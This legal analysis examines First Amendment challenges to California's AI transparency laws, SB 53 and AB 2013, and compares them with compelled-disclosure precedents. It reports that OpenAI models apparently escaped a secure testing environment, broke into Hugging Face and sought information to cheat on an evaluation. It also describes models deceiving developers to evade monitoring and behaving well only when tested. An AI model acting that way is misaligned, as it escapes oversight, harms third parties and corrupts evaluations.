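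That uncertainty explains the judge's warning that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) shows that he contrasted this with the likelihood of success that an injunction requires. xAI's evidence was part of the problem. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals" concerning the industry. He also found the record too thin on vagueness and the trade-secret claim too abstract, so better evidence could change the result.

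On appeal, xAI asked for strict scrutiny and added in its reply brief that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. California defended the summaries as factual product information that helps people compare systems and see where biases or limitations might come from. That argument ties the summaries more closely to purchasing decisions, but it also gives xAI a possible response. Bernal had rejected the company's theory about bias partly because the statute does not mention bias, and the state now says the summaries may reveal it.

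Several groups supported the state in amicus briefs, which let outsiders advise a court. The Knight First Amendment Institute's brief is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech. The institute argues that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, according to its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. It asks the court to affirm on the speech claim only.

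Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed another brief, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief mainly argues that a training-data summary is no different from an ingredient label and easily passes *Zauderer*, according to *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) by S.T.O.P., a privacy group. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that the summaries express opinions, but a weaker answer to the trade-secret claim, since a label can also inform competitors.

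The Center for AI and Digital Policy and several AI researchers made the more technical argument that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Without those facts, for example, people may not know that a model was trained on the questions later used to test it. This is the kind of evidence *Central Hudson* requires, because it connects the disclosure to a problem buyers face.

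Popular AI reports that at the argument on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard for the state because almost any fact about how a company makes a product could help someone compare it with another. The Second Circuit set one possible limit in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), holding that consumer curiosity alone could not justify requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Under that approach, California would have to show what buyers can do with the information.

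The appeal in xAI's case was still undecided in late November. *Sanchez*, decided nine days before the argument, binds the panel unless the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. The decision helps California argue that the summaries are commercial speech. The summaries describe the developer's past conduct, and they concern a product that people can buy or use, so they are more closely linked to a transaction than emissions are to investment. xAI's best reply is that some of the 12 topics require judgment. A developer may know where it got a text but not whether copyright protects it, and explaining how data serves a system's purpose is partly a matter of interpretation.

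### What explains the outcomes

The table compares the required statements on four features that appear repeatedly in the opinions.

| Required statement | Past fact or forecast | Whose conduct | Link to a sale | Framing | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of state abortion services (*NIFLA*) | Fact | The state's | None, since clinics did not offer the services | State's script on a divisive topic | Fails even intermediate scrutiny |
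| Phone radiation warning (Berkeley) | Fact | The phone buyer's | Direct, at the point of sale | City's script, tied to federal guidelines | *Zauderer*; survives |
| Content categories (*X Corp.*) | Mostly fact | The company's | Too weak | State's contested categories | Strict scrutiny; probably fails |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions (*Sanchez*) | Past fact | The company's, including the energy it uses | Through investors | Neutral measurement | Intermediate scrutiny; probably survives |
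| Scope 3 emissions (*Sanchez*) | Past fact, often estimated | Other businesses' | Too weak | Neutral measurement | Strict scrutiny; probably fails |
| Climate risk (*Sanchez*) | Forecast and value judgment | The company's plans and outside events | Too weak | State's framework on a divisive topic | Strict scrutiny; probably fails |
| Training-data summary (*xAI*) | Past fact | The company's | Helps buyers compare products | Neutral list of topics | Intermediate scrutiny; injunction denied, appeal pending |

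No single feature accounts for every result. The requirement to disclose Scope 3 figures probably fails even though they describe the past, and X Corp. won its challenge even though it had to report on its own conduct. Formally, the link to a sale matters most, because without it the speech is noncommercial and strict scrutiny applies. But judges seem to find that link more readily when the statement is a checkable fact about the company itself, so in practice the other features help decide whether the link is close enough.

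The line depends more on what the required words imply than on who writes them. Berkeley's retailers lost even though they had to repeat the city's message. X Corp. could write its own reports but still won, because the categories it had to report on were in dispute.

The cases also differ in who holds the information, which the table doesn't show. In *NIFLA* and the glyphosate case, California already knew what it wanted people to hear, so it could have said it itself. It cannot know how much diesel a company burned or which websites a developer copied unless the company discloses it. Even the reporting company often has to get Scope 3 data from someone else. This may explain why the court thought state estimates were an adequate substitute for Scope 3 reports but not for Scopes 1 and 2, although it also applied a stricter test to Scope 3.

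### Rulings that are hard to reconcile

Climate change, like abortion, is politically divisive. If a divisive topic is enough to make a true statement controversial, even Scope 1 figures should fall outside *Zauderer*. The *Sanchez* majority avoided this problem by upholding the requirement to report them under a stricter test. It emphasized what companies did not have to say, which suggests that it cared more about the required statement than about the subject. That approach is closer to the Berkeley ruling than to the broad reading of *NIFLA*.

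The treatment of forecasts is also hard to reconcile with securities law. Federal rules have long required public companies to describe the main risks to their business, a description that is partly prediction. Courts have also applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule that made companies give their reasons for buying back their own shares, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note. A disclosure requirement is therefore not unconstitutional merely because it calls for prediction or explanation. The securities rules serve people trading particular securities, whereas SB 261 also covered private companies and required disclosures on a contested public question. Courts might treat a risk report differently if it were more closely tied to a transaction and its subject were less political, but no ruling described here settles that.

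The line between a company's own conduct and other people's is also unclear. Scope 2 emissions come from the power plant that supplies a company's electricity, but the court still grouped them with the company's own operations, presumably because the company decides how much power to use. Yet a company also decides which trucks to buy, and the emissions from making them fall in Scope 3. The distinction is clearer as a matter of degree, because a company can read its electricity use from a meter but can seldom measure what happens in a supplier's factory.

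In June 2026, before *Sanchez*, Sokhansanj and Arnold suggested that courts may be treating disclosures that portray a product as harmful with more suspicion than those that explain how it works, without saying so. The ruling on Scopes 1 and 2 weakens that theory, since the court upheld the required emissions figures partly because they act as warnings. The acrylamide and glyphosate rulings still support it. One way to reconcile these rulings is that emissions figures let readers judge the danger themselves, while a cancer warning gives them the government's conclusion.

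Bernal's reluctance to use *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising is also hard to reconcile with the Berkeley ruling, since the radiation warning was meant to protect health and safety. *Sanchez* left the question open for emissions data. The panel in xAI's case could answer it for AI companies or, as in *Sanchez*, uphold the law under intermediate scrutiny without deciding the question.

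## How SB 53's disclosure clauses fare under those rulings

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 by late November 2026, so no court has applied these rulings to it. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster analyzed *Sanchez* within days, but for companies that have to file climate reports. There seems to be no published analysis of what the decision means for SB 53, so any forecast relies on analogy to other laws. The main precedent, *Sanchez*, may also change. WilmerHale put the deadline for requesting a rehearing at around November 23 and thought Supreme Court review was possible.

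xAI's appeal over AB 2013 could affect SB 53 sooner than a direct challenge. The company, now called SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, partly because it says California is discriminating against its viewpoint. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company on free speech could endanger disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois. The company's trade-secret and vagueness claims pose less of a threat to other laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, which filed a brief for the state, expects the courts to favor California.

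### The public disclosures, from safest to most exposed

The middle column of this table gives the closest thing a court has said about another law. The last column is a prediction.

| What SB 53 makes a developer publish | Closest judicial statement | Prediction for SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses | Training-data summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people compare models (trial court, *xAI*) | Survives |
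| Safety framework | A state could require disclosure of existing content-moderation policies (*X Corp.*, as a suggestion) | Probably survives |
| Justification for changing the framework | *Zauderer* covers a company's reasons for buying back its shares (Fifth Circuit) | Uncertain, but more likely to survive than not |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Climate-risk reports probably fail strict scrutiny (*Sanchez*) | Most exposed; the results are safer than the judgments |

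Most of the basic facts in the transparency report, such as the release date and supported languages, help a buyer choose between models. Only the intended uses leave room for judgment, and the developer describes those uses of its own product in its own words. Judge Bernal's reasoning, as Sokhansanj and Arnold report it, extends to an "actual or potential" transaction. It could therefore cover a lab that gives its model away, since a company may release a free model to attract paying customers.

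The safety framework resembles the existing policies that the *X Corp.* panel thought a state could make a platform disclose. The developer writes its own framework and must then comply with it, so the document is more like contract terms than an essay about AI risk.

Two features of the law weaken this comparison. The panel was discussing policies that a company already had, whereas SB 53 requires a developer with no framework to write one covering ten topics. Some of those topics also have little to do with a sale, such as the risk that a model used only inside the company will get around the company's oversight. A court could class that topic as noncommercial speech while accepting the rest, much as the *Sanchez* panel treated the three scopes of emissions differently.

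The duty to justify a material change is riskier because it requires an explanation. A developer that relaxed a threshold because a rival had released a similar model without safeguards would have to defend that decision publicly within 30 days. The share-buyback ruling helps the state, since a company's reasons for a decision it has already made can count as factual. But that ruling concerned securities transactions, which changes to a safety framework are not. (The Fifth Circuit later vacated the buyback rule for reasons unrelated to speech.) A drafter could reduce the risk by replacing "justification" with "the reasons for the change", which does not imply that the company must persuade anyone.

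### How risk summaries resemble climate-risk reports

The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the hardest part of SB 53 to defend, largely because of how the California Legislature defined the risk. The definition covers only incidents in which a frontier model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
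- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

A challenger would argue that this closely matches what the court rejected in SB 261. Whether a risk is foreseeable and material is a prediction that nobody can check when the developer publishes it. It depends partly on facts about strangers, such as how many want to make a nerve agent and how skilled they are. The court refused to treat Scope 3 reports as commercial speech because they concerned "diffuse third-party conduct" (as quoted by WilmerHale). A challenger could describe misuse of a model the same way.

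The state also chose which risks developers must address, so a developer that considers loss of control implausible still has to explain how it assesses that risk. In a16z's panel discussion, Allon Kedem said the social media laws failed partly because making a company describe its policies in the government's language changes its message.

The Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling on reports about risks to children may be an even closer precedent than *Sanchez*. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the law at issue as requiring online businesses to report the risks their products posed to children and the steps they took to reduce them. The court applied strict scrutiny even though each company was reporting on its own product. A state therefore cannot defend SB 53's summaries merely by arguing that they concern the developer's own model.

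The apparent speaker also matters. William Jay, another lawyer on a16z's panel, thinks companies have their weakest First Amendment claims against factual government warnings, because the message clearly comes from the government. A risk summary, however, appears under the developer's name. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also exempts only reasonable, good-faith errors. A challenger could therefore argue that California requires a company to make a forecast and then threatens to penalize it if the attorney general finds the forecast unreasonable.

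If a court applied strict scrutiny, it would almost certainly accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. California would still have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. One possible alternative is confidential reporting to the state, which SB 53 already uses for large developers' summaries about internal use.

### How they differ

California would first answer that the two laws concern different dangers. SB 261 required a company to predict what climate change might do to its finances. SB 53 concerns what a company's product might do to other people, a kind of risk that manufacturers of drugs, cars and aircraft routinely have to investigate.

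The wording of SB 53 also limits what a developer has to say. The developer must summarize assessments "conducted pursuant to" its own framework, so it has chosen the method and the threshold and has usually finished the assessments before writing the summary. A statement such as "We tested the model and judged it to be below our threshold" describes what the company did, so it remains true even if the judgment later turns out to be wrong.

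A challenger would reply that this argument is circular, because the state requires the developer to have a framework, requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk, and then describes the resulting opinion as an existing fact about the company. This is a good objection for a company that would otherwise make no such assessment, but it is weaker for the major developers. According to the legislature's findings, they had already published frameworks voluntarily, so it may matter which company sues.

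The state can also connect each summary to a product. SB 53 requires a summary when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. In *Sanchez*, by contrast, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the climate disclosures were not tied to any particular product.

But buyers have more use for some of this information than for the rest. A bank that plans to let a model manage its computer systems would obviously want to know whether the model might evade a user's control or carry out a cyberattack. It has less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, since the bank faces no more of that danger than anyone else. To show that the pathogen risk matters to buyers, California would probably need to argue that customers avoid suppliers whose products might cause a disaster, or that a developer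 might have to withdraw a dangerous model on which customers depend.

The state would be unwise to base its argument on investors instead, although that worked for Scope 1 and 2 emissions. SB 261 was expressly about financial risk, which matters most to investors, and the court still classed its reports as noncommercial speech.

California can also distinguish the child-safety ruling. The panel objected to making companies assess the risk that children would see disfavored speech, but it said that requiring businesses to measure other risks and report them to the government might not be a problem. SB 53's categories mostly describe crimes and physical harm. Almost everyone agrees that a mass-casualty attack would be bad, even if they disagree about how likely a model is to cause one. SB 261, by contrast, required companies to say how climate change should influence their business strategy,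 which is much closer to a political question.

On balance, California has the better argument on test results, but its challengers have the better one on overall judgments of danger. A court could uphold the duty to report that a model scored 40 percent on a virology test and reject the duty to say what the score implies about the risk of an epidemic. The required summaries of outside evaluators' involvement and of other steps taken under the framework should be easier to defend because they concern past facts. The *Sanchez* panel rejected a duty to list measures a company had adopted, but that duty depended on which climate risks the company had identified, while SB 53's equivalent depends on the developer's framework.

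Evidence may decide a close case. In *Sanchez*, California had studies showing that reporting on Scopes 1 and 2 reduced emissions, and it lost on other points where it had little evidence. SB 53's findings contain no comparable evidence that publishing risk summaries makes AI models safer. In the AB 2013 appeal, the state relies on "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. An interest that general may be enough to justify requiring a release date. For risk summaries, California should be ready to show that someone uses them, for example that outside researchers have found errors in published assessments or that customers have rejected a model because of its assessment.

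### The Institute for Law & AI's advice and NetChoice's objection

Sokhansanj and Arnold, whose article the Institute for Law & AI published in June 2026, think legislators can avoid many of these problems through drafting. They start with the problem a law is meant to solve and the information needed to solve it, then apply their three rules: the law should ask for facts, tie them to products, and avoid the government's framing. For example, they consider a requirement to disclose the sources of training data easier to defend than a requirement to assess possible bias.

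By these standards, SB 53 does well on most points. Its framework duty concerns a developer's own practices, and its transparency report accompanies a particular model. It does worst on judgments, because it requires assessments of catastrophic risk as well as the facts behind them. Imposing the state's framing is harder to avoid, because a law about catastrophic risk has to define the term, or developers could report on whatever they liked. SB 53 limits this problem by defining the risk in terms of outcomes, such as deaths and property damage, and leaving the thresholds to developers.

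Sokhansanj and Arnold also warn that a badly designed statute can do harm beyond its own defeat in court, because the precedent may make better statutes harder to defend. California's climate laws may already have had this effect. To defend SB 53, the state now has to distinguish a ruling on SB 261, which lawmakers wrote for quite a different purpose.

NetChoice doubts careful wording can save even the framework duty. In testimony on April 6, 2026 against SB 2171, a Tennessee bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, NetChoice (2026) called such plans "compelled expressions of corporate policy and judgment". It argued that since *NIFLA*, courts have applied heightened scrutiny to disclosures that go beyond pure fact to cover a company's methods and organization. Its examples were descriptions of how a company "defines and assesses thresholds" and "institutes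 internal governance practices". SB 53 uses nearly the same language, so California would probably face a similar argument.

The argument that these disclosures are opinion is strongest where a law makes a company develop a policy it doesn't have, and less persuasive where the company already follows the policy. A threshold reflects judgment, as do a store's return policy and a bank's lending criteria, but it is still a fact that the company uses it. If any document reflecting a company's judgment counted as opinion, a state could hardly require a business to disclose its own terms of service, yet the *X Corp.* panel suggested that a state could.

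NetChoice also described the plans as "compelled commercial disclosures". This description helps the state, perhaps unintentionally, because the state's hardest task in defending the framework is showing that the required speech is commercial. If it is, a court should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. A litigant would probably choose different words, as the business groups did in *Sanchez* when they argued that none of the required speech was commercial.

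NetChoice added that Tennessee might have to defend the bill against the federal government. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require AI developers to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment. He also directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws.

### Rewriting the risk-summary clause

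A legislature that followed the institute's advice might replace the duty to summarize risk assessments and their results with something like this:

> When a large frontier developer deploys a new frontier model, it shall publish a record of each test it ran to measure whether the model can assist in making a weapon, conduct a cyberattack, or evade human control. Each record shall state the date, the model version, who ran the test, the task, which safeguards were active, the result, and any threshold the developer had set in advance. A developer that ran no test for one of these abilities shall say so. Nothing in this section requires a developer to state whether a model is safe or how likely any harm is.

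Under the current clause, a developer might write that it considers the risk of its model helping a novice make a biological weapon to be low. Under the rewritten clause it might report that an outside laboratory gave 60 novices a set of planning tasks, that those with access to the model completed 34 percent and those without it 25 percent, and that the developer had set its threshold at double the unaided rate. (The numbers are invented.)

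The second statement is much closer to a Scope 1 figure because it describes something the company did, and an auditor could check it against the laboratory's records. The requirement to admit that no test took place resembles the yes-or-no question about content categories that the *X Corp.* panel thought a state could ask. The state still chooses the three abilities, but a developer can answer without accepting that any of them is a real danger.

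The public would lose several kinds of information, most importantly the developer's conclusion. Few readers can tell whether a rise from 25 to 34 percent is alarming, whereas the developer's staff know how hard the tasks were and how well such tests have predicted misuse. A list of scores also omits dangers that no test measures. For example, researchers might suspect that a model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested, but have no number for this. An assessment can include that suspicion, but the rewritten clause would not require anyone to mention it.

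The attorney general could also prove more easily that a developer had misreported a score than that its risk estimate was unreasonable. But a developer could publish accurate, reassuring scores while privately believing the model to be dangerous, without violating this clause. The existing ban on misleading statements might still apply, though the state would have to show that accurate figures gave a false impression. A developer might also avoid tests that could produce embarrassing results, because it would have to publish them. The current clause already gives developers some reason to avoid such tests, but requiring a detailed record would give them more.

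A legislature could recover some of what is lost by requiring the developer to report what it did after seeing the results, such as delaying the release or adding a safeguard. Those actions are also facts, and they indicate how seriously the company took the scores. Developers could still publish their overall judgments voluntarily.

### The pull back toward SB 1047

The rewritten clause still requires disclosure, but less of it. A legislature could instead regulate the danger directly, which the *Sanchez* court, according to Morrison Foerster, treated as less restrictive than requiring climate-risk reports. This reasoning suggests that a state worried about AI and biological weapons should require developers to test their models and install safeguards, as SB 1047 would have done, rather than publish their opinions about the risk. Companies that defeat disclosure requirements may therefore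 give legislators a reason to write stricter laws like SB 1047, which the industry opposed in 2024.

The state has some room to contest this reasoning. The court offered direct regulation as an alternative only for the goal of reducing emissions, and for informing investors it suggested incentives for voluntary disclosure. A legislature that justifies risk summaries as information for buyers would therefore have to explain why voluntary disclosure is not enough. SB 53's findings already state that voluntary reporting has been inconsistent.

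California could also argue that it does not yet know what to require. Legislators can limit carbon dioxide emissions by the ton, but they have no comparable unit for the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon. The experts whom Newsom convened favored disclosure partly so that the state could learn what works. Under strict scrutiny, an alternative counts against a law only if it would be reasonably effective, and a vague duty of care might not be.

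This argument will weaken as testing improves. Once a state can identify a reliable test for a dangerous ability, a court may ask why the state requires developers to write about the danger instead of requiring them to run the test and fix what they find. Drafters would then have a sound constitutional reason to return to conduct rules, though a governor could still veto them.

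## Confidential reports to a regulator

A legislature worried about a compelled-speech challenge can make a company report to an official instead of the public. The company then does not have to give its customers a message, and its rivals do not see the details. SB 53 takes this approach to serious incidents and to the risks of a developer's internal use of its own models. States have sometimes defended such reports by arguing that the First Amendment does not apply when only the government reads them. Courts have mostly rejected that argument in its strongest form, although confidentiality can still help a state in other ways.

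### What developers send to the state

The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The bill originally directed incident reports to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly's analysis of July 2025. After the change, the office that reads the reports is no longer the one that sues developers.

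Large frontier developers send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and explains in writing. A company may use a powerful model for months, for example to write code or run experiments, before releasing it. SB 53 requires no transparency report until deployment, so these summaries may be the state's only regular source of information about the model before then.

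All frontier developers, large or not, must also report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature limited these to four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and the model causes death or injury.
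- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

The report gives the incident's date, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. It is due within 15 days of discovery. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Developers file through an online portal, which also accepts incident reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

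### How SB 53 keeps the reports confidential

Inside Cal OES, only staff with "a specific need to know" may see reports about internal use, and the office must guard those reports against unauthorized access. They are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's open-records law, as are incident reports and employees' reports to the state about a danger or a violation.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but that wording leaves the decision to them. The clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, so developers could argue that Cal OES cannot share them.

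From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It does not have to produce one for the internal-use summaries.

The protections have at least two gaps. The records exemption covers incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", so a developer that sends an urgent warning to a city police department may have to rely on another exemption. Once a report reaches a federal agency, federal open-records law governs its release. That law exempts confidential business information, but California does not control how an agency applies the exemption.

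SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they must publish, as opposed to those they submit confidentially, where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. A developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This answers part of the takings objection, since no developer has to publish a trade secret.

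### Why the law needs findings about secrecy

Since voters passed Proposition 59 in 2004, California's constitution has given the public a right of access to government records. Any later statute that limits this right must include findings that identify the interest the limit protects and show why that interest needs protection, and courts must read the limit narrowly. These requirements are separate from the First Amendment and protect the public rather than the company.

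SB 53's one-sentence finding is that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The corresponding finding in SB 1047 also cited "corporate proprietary information". By leaving that out, the legislature based SB 53's secrecy on public safety alone. Someone seeking a report about an incident that is long over could argue that this reason no longer applies, though the exemption has no time limit.

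### What SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General

Under SB 1047, developers could have withheld less from the state, because the Attorney General could have obtained the unredacted safety protocol and audit report on request.

| | SB 1047 as enrolled | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of the published safety document | Attorney General gets it on request | No right to it on request |
| Explanation of redactions | Not required | Required, as far as secrecy permits |
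| How long the developer keeps the full text | While the model is available, plus five years | Five years |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General, with no specific records exemption | To Cal OES, exempt from records requests |
| Employee complaints | Attorney General may release them, with redactions, in the public interest | Exempt from records requests |

Under SB 53, an Attorney General who suspects that a redaction hides a violation has to use general investigative powers, such as a subpoena. The five-year rule requires the developer to keep the unredacted text, so it can be subpoenaed during that time. But SB 1047's right of access would have let the state check a protocol routinely, without opening an investigation.

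### Donor lists and *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*

The Supreme Court considered confidential filings in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities raising money in the state to file a copy of a federal tax form naming their major donors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. The Attorney General used the forms to police fraud and promised to keep them private. Two conservative charities refused to hand over their lists because they feared that donors would be harassed.

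The trial went badly for the state. The charities found nearly 2,000 confidential forms that the Attorney General's office had mistakenly posted on its website. An expert witness discovered he could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a digit in a web address. The trial judge also found that the office had rarely used the donor lists to investigate anyone.

The Supreme Court struck down the requirement on its face, six to three. The justices in the majority disagreed about whether strict scrutiny should apply, but they agreed that the requirement failed even "exacting scrutiny". That test requires a substantial relation to an important government interest and, the Court held, narrow tailoring, though the state need not choose the least restrictive means. California collected lists from tens of thousands of charities a year to investigate very few. It had not seriously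 considered using subpoenas or audit letters instead.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a state's assurances of confidentiality "may reduce the burden" of disclosure but "do not eliminate it". He relied on *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), which concerned an Arkansas law making teachers list every organization they belonged to. The Court had recognized that teachers would feel pressure even if only their employer saw the list. Roberts added in a footnote that California's own assurances were "not worth much" after the leaks. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the Court should have required evidence that a confidential filing would deter donors.

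The case concerns freedom of association, so it applies less directly to AI laws. A summary of what a model might do inside a company does not reveal who supports an unpopular cause. But the Court rejected the idea that the First Amendment stops mattering when only the government reads the information.

### Reports on risks to children and *NetChoice v. Bonta*

The Ninth Circuit extended that point to compelled speech in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a different case from the one of the same name about personalized feeds. It concerned the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. The Act required a business to write an assessment before offering a new online service that children were likely to use. The assessment had to cover the risks the service's design posed to children, including the risk that they might see harmful or potentially harmful content. The business then had to make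 a timed plan to reduce those risks.

The business gave the Attorney General a copy of the assessment within five business days of a written request, but did not publish it. The law kept the copy confidential and exempt from public-records requests. California argued that the First Amendment therefore did not apply.

The panel disagreed, noting that the state had cited no authority explaining why confidentiality would make the First Amendment irrelevant to a duty to create the report. It cited *Americans for Prosperity* in saying that the amendment may apply even when a speaker has to disclose something only to the government.

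The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses give opinions on the harm that speech, including other people's, might do to children, rather than because the reports went to a regulator. Those opinions were not connected to any commercial transaction. The timed plans added to the constitutional problem because they effectively recruited companies to censor content for the state. The court thought California could instead encourage voluntary content filters, educate parents and children, and enforce existing criminal laws. It kept the reporting requirement blocked but lifted the injunction on much of the rest of the act so that the trial judge could apply the *Moody* standard.

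The decision does not settle how much confidentiality helps a law once a court applies the First Amendment. Keeping a report private is less intrusive than publishing it, which may matter when the court considers tailoring.

### Routine filings in finance, medicine and aviation

Federal agencies require a great many reports, and companies rarely challenge them as compelled speech. Several closely resemble SB 53's:

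- **Securities.** Many advisers to hedge funds and other private funds file a confidential form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulators use to watch for threats to the financial system. Large hedge fund advisers must report certain emergencies, such as extraordinary losses, within 72 hours.
- **Drugs.** A manufacturer has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a side effect that is both serious and unexpected.
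- **Aviation.** The manufacturer of a certified aircraft generally has 24 hours to report specified failures and defects to the Federal Aviation Administration.

If courts applied strict scrutiny to every duty to inform the government, all such duties would be in doubt, including the duty to file tax returns. Some courts have avoided that result by treating these reports differently from public messages. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer objected to a tax form that required him to name clients who had paid large sums in cash. The Eighth Circuit rejected his compelled-speech claim because he only had to give the government information, not spread a message he disagreed with. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings, partly because the SEC was the only audience.

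The Supreme Court made a related suggestion in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). It struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their money went to charity. As a less burdensome alternative, it said the state could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already filed. The Court evidently did not object to requiring the filing.

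The best argument for leniency is that a confidential report doesn't distort public debate. When a company has to publish a statement, readers may take it as the company's view, and the company may have to spend money to correct them. An official who reads a mandatory form knows that the company had to write it. The government also needs facts from private parties to do its work, which is why it can compel a witness to testify.

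A challenger could reply that confidentiality does not remove the pressure on a company that must report to an official with power over it, as the teachers in *Shelton* had to do. The challenger could also argue that drug and aircraft makers file reports as part of a system in which the government approves their products, while SB 53 has no licensing requirement. Hedge funds do not need the SEC's approval for their investments either, which weakens the second reply. But *Sindel* and *Full Value* predate *Americans for Prosperity*, and a court in California is bound by *NetChoice*, not by either of them.

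### How SB 53's filings would probably fare

The incident-reporting requirement would probably survive a challenge even if the First Amendment applies in full. The reports describe past events that the state has no other reliable way to learn about, and prompt warning can save lives. Only the explanation of why an incident qualifies calls for much judgment, and a developer may dislike giving it because it resembles an admission. Under federal drug rules, a side-effect report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm. SB 53 has no such clause, and the state could add one with very little downside.

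The internal-use summaries are more open to constitutional challenge. Like the public risk summaries, they contain predictions and judgments, and no sale is involved because the model has not been released. California therefore could not easily call them commercial speech. Its better argument, also available for the public summaries, is that the reports concern crimes and physical harm rather than lawful content. SB 53 also requires a summary of "any assessment" the developer has made, but not the content-related plan that the children's law required. But the developer's framework must cover internal use, so in practice the state requires some assessment.

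The comparison with the donor lists favors California on scale, because SB 53 covers few companies, all of them building the technology the state is worried about. But a court might ask what Cal OES does with the summaries. The act requires the office to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries. If the office files them unread, a challenger could compare them to the donor lists that the Attorney General rarely used. A leak would damage the state's case even more.

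A challenger could also argue, as the charities did, that subpoenas are enough. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California subpoenaed OpenAI in October 2026 as part of an investigation into the company's security. The investigation followed an attack that the companies involved had already made public. The state's best reason for requiring reports in advance is that it cannot subpoena records of an incident it does not know about.

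### What the public does not learn

Secrecy limits who can check a developer's account. CalMatters points out that the yearly incident report will not reveal which models were involved, and that the state may redact what companies call trade secrets from the reports it shares with legislators. So few companies build frontier models that technical details could identify the developer, so Cal OES may have to leave those out too. A researcher could then learn that three models deceived their developers without learning how, or whether the same safeguard failed each time.

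The older reporting systems are less secretive. The Food and Drug Administration publishes a database of side-effect reports with patients' names removed, and federal investigators publish detailed accounts of air crashes. Other manufacturers can learn from both. A state could similarly publish each AI incident report once the developer has fixed the weakness. This would bring back some of the compelled-speech problem, but *Riley* suggests that the problem is less serious when the state does the publishing.

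The secrecy also weakens the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, in which outsiders check what developers disclose. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the act when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was in compliance and that the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The group could make its accusation because OpenAI's framework was public, but nobody outside the state government could base such an accusation on an internal-use summary.

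### The first year and the Hugging Face attack

There is little official evidence of how the confidential system has worked. The first yearly report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so there is no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

The best evidence comes from an attack outside the reporting system, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in July 2026. KQED reported that Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that OpenAI traced the attack to several models, including one it had not yet released. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the models had escaped a secure testing environment and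 were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation.

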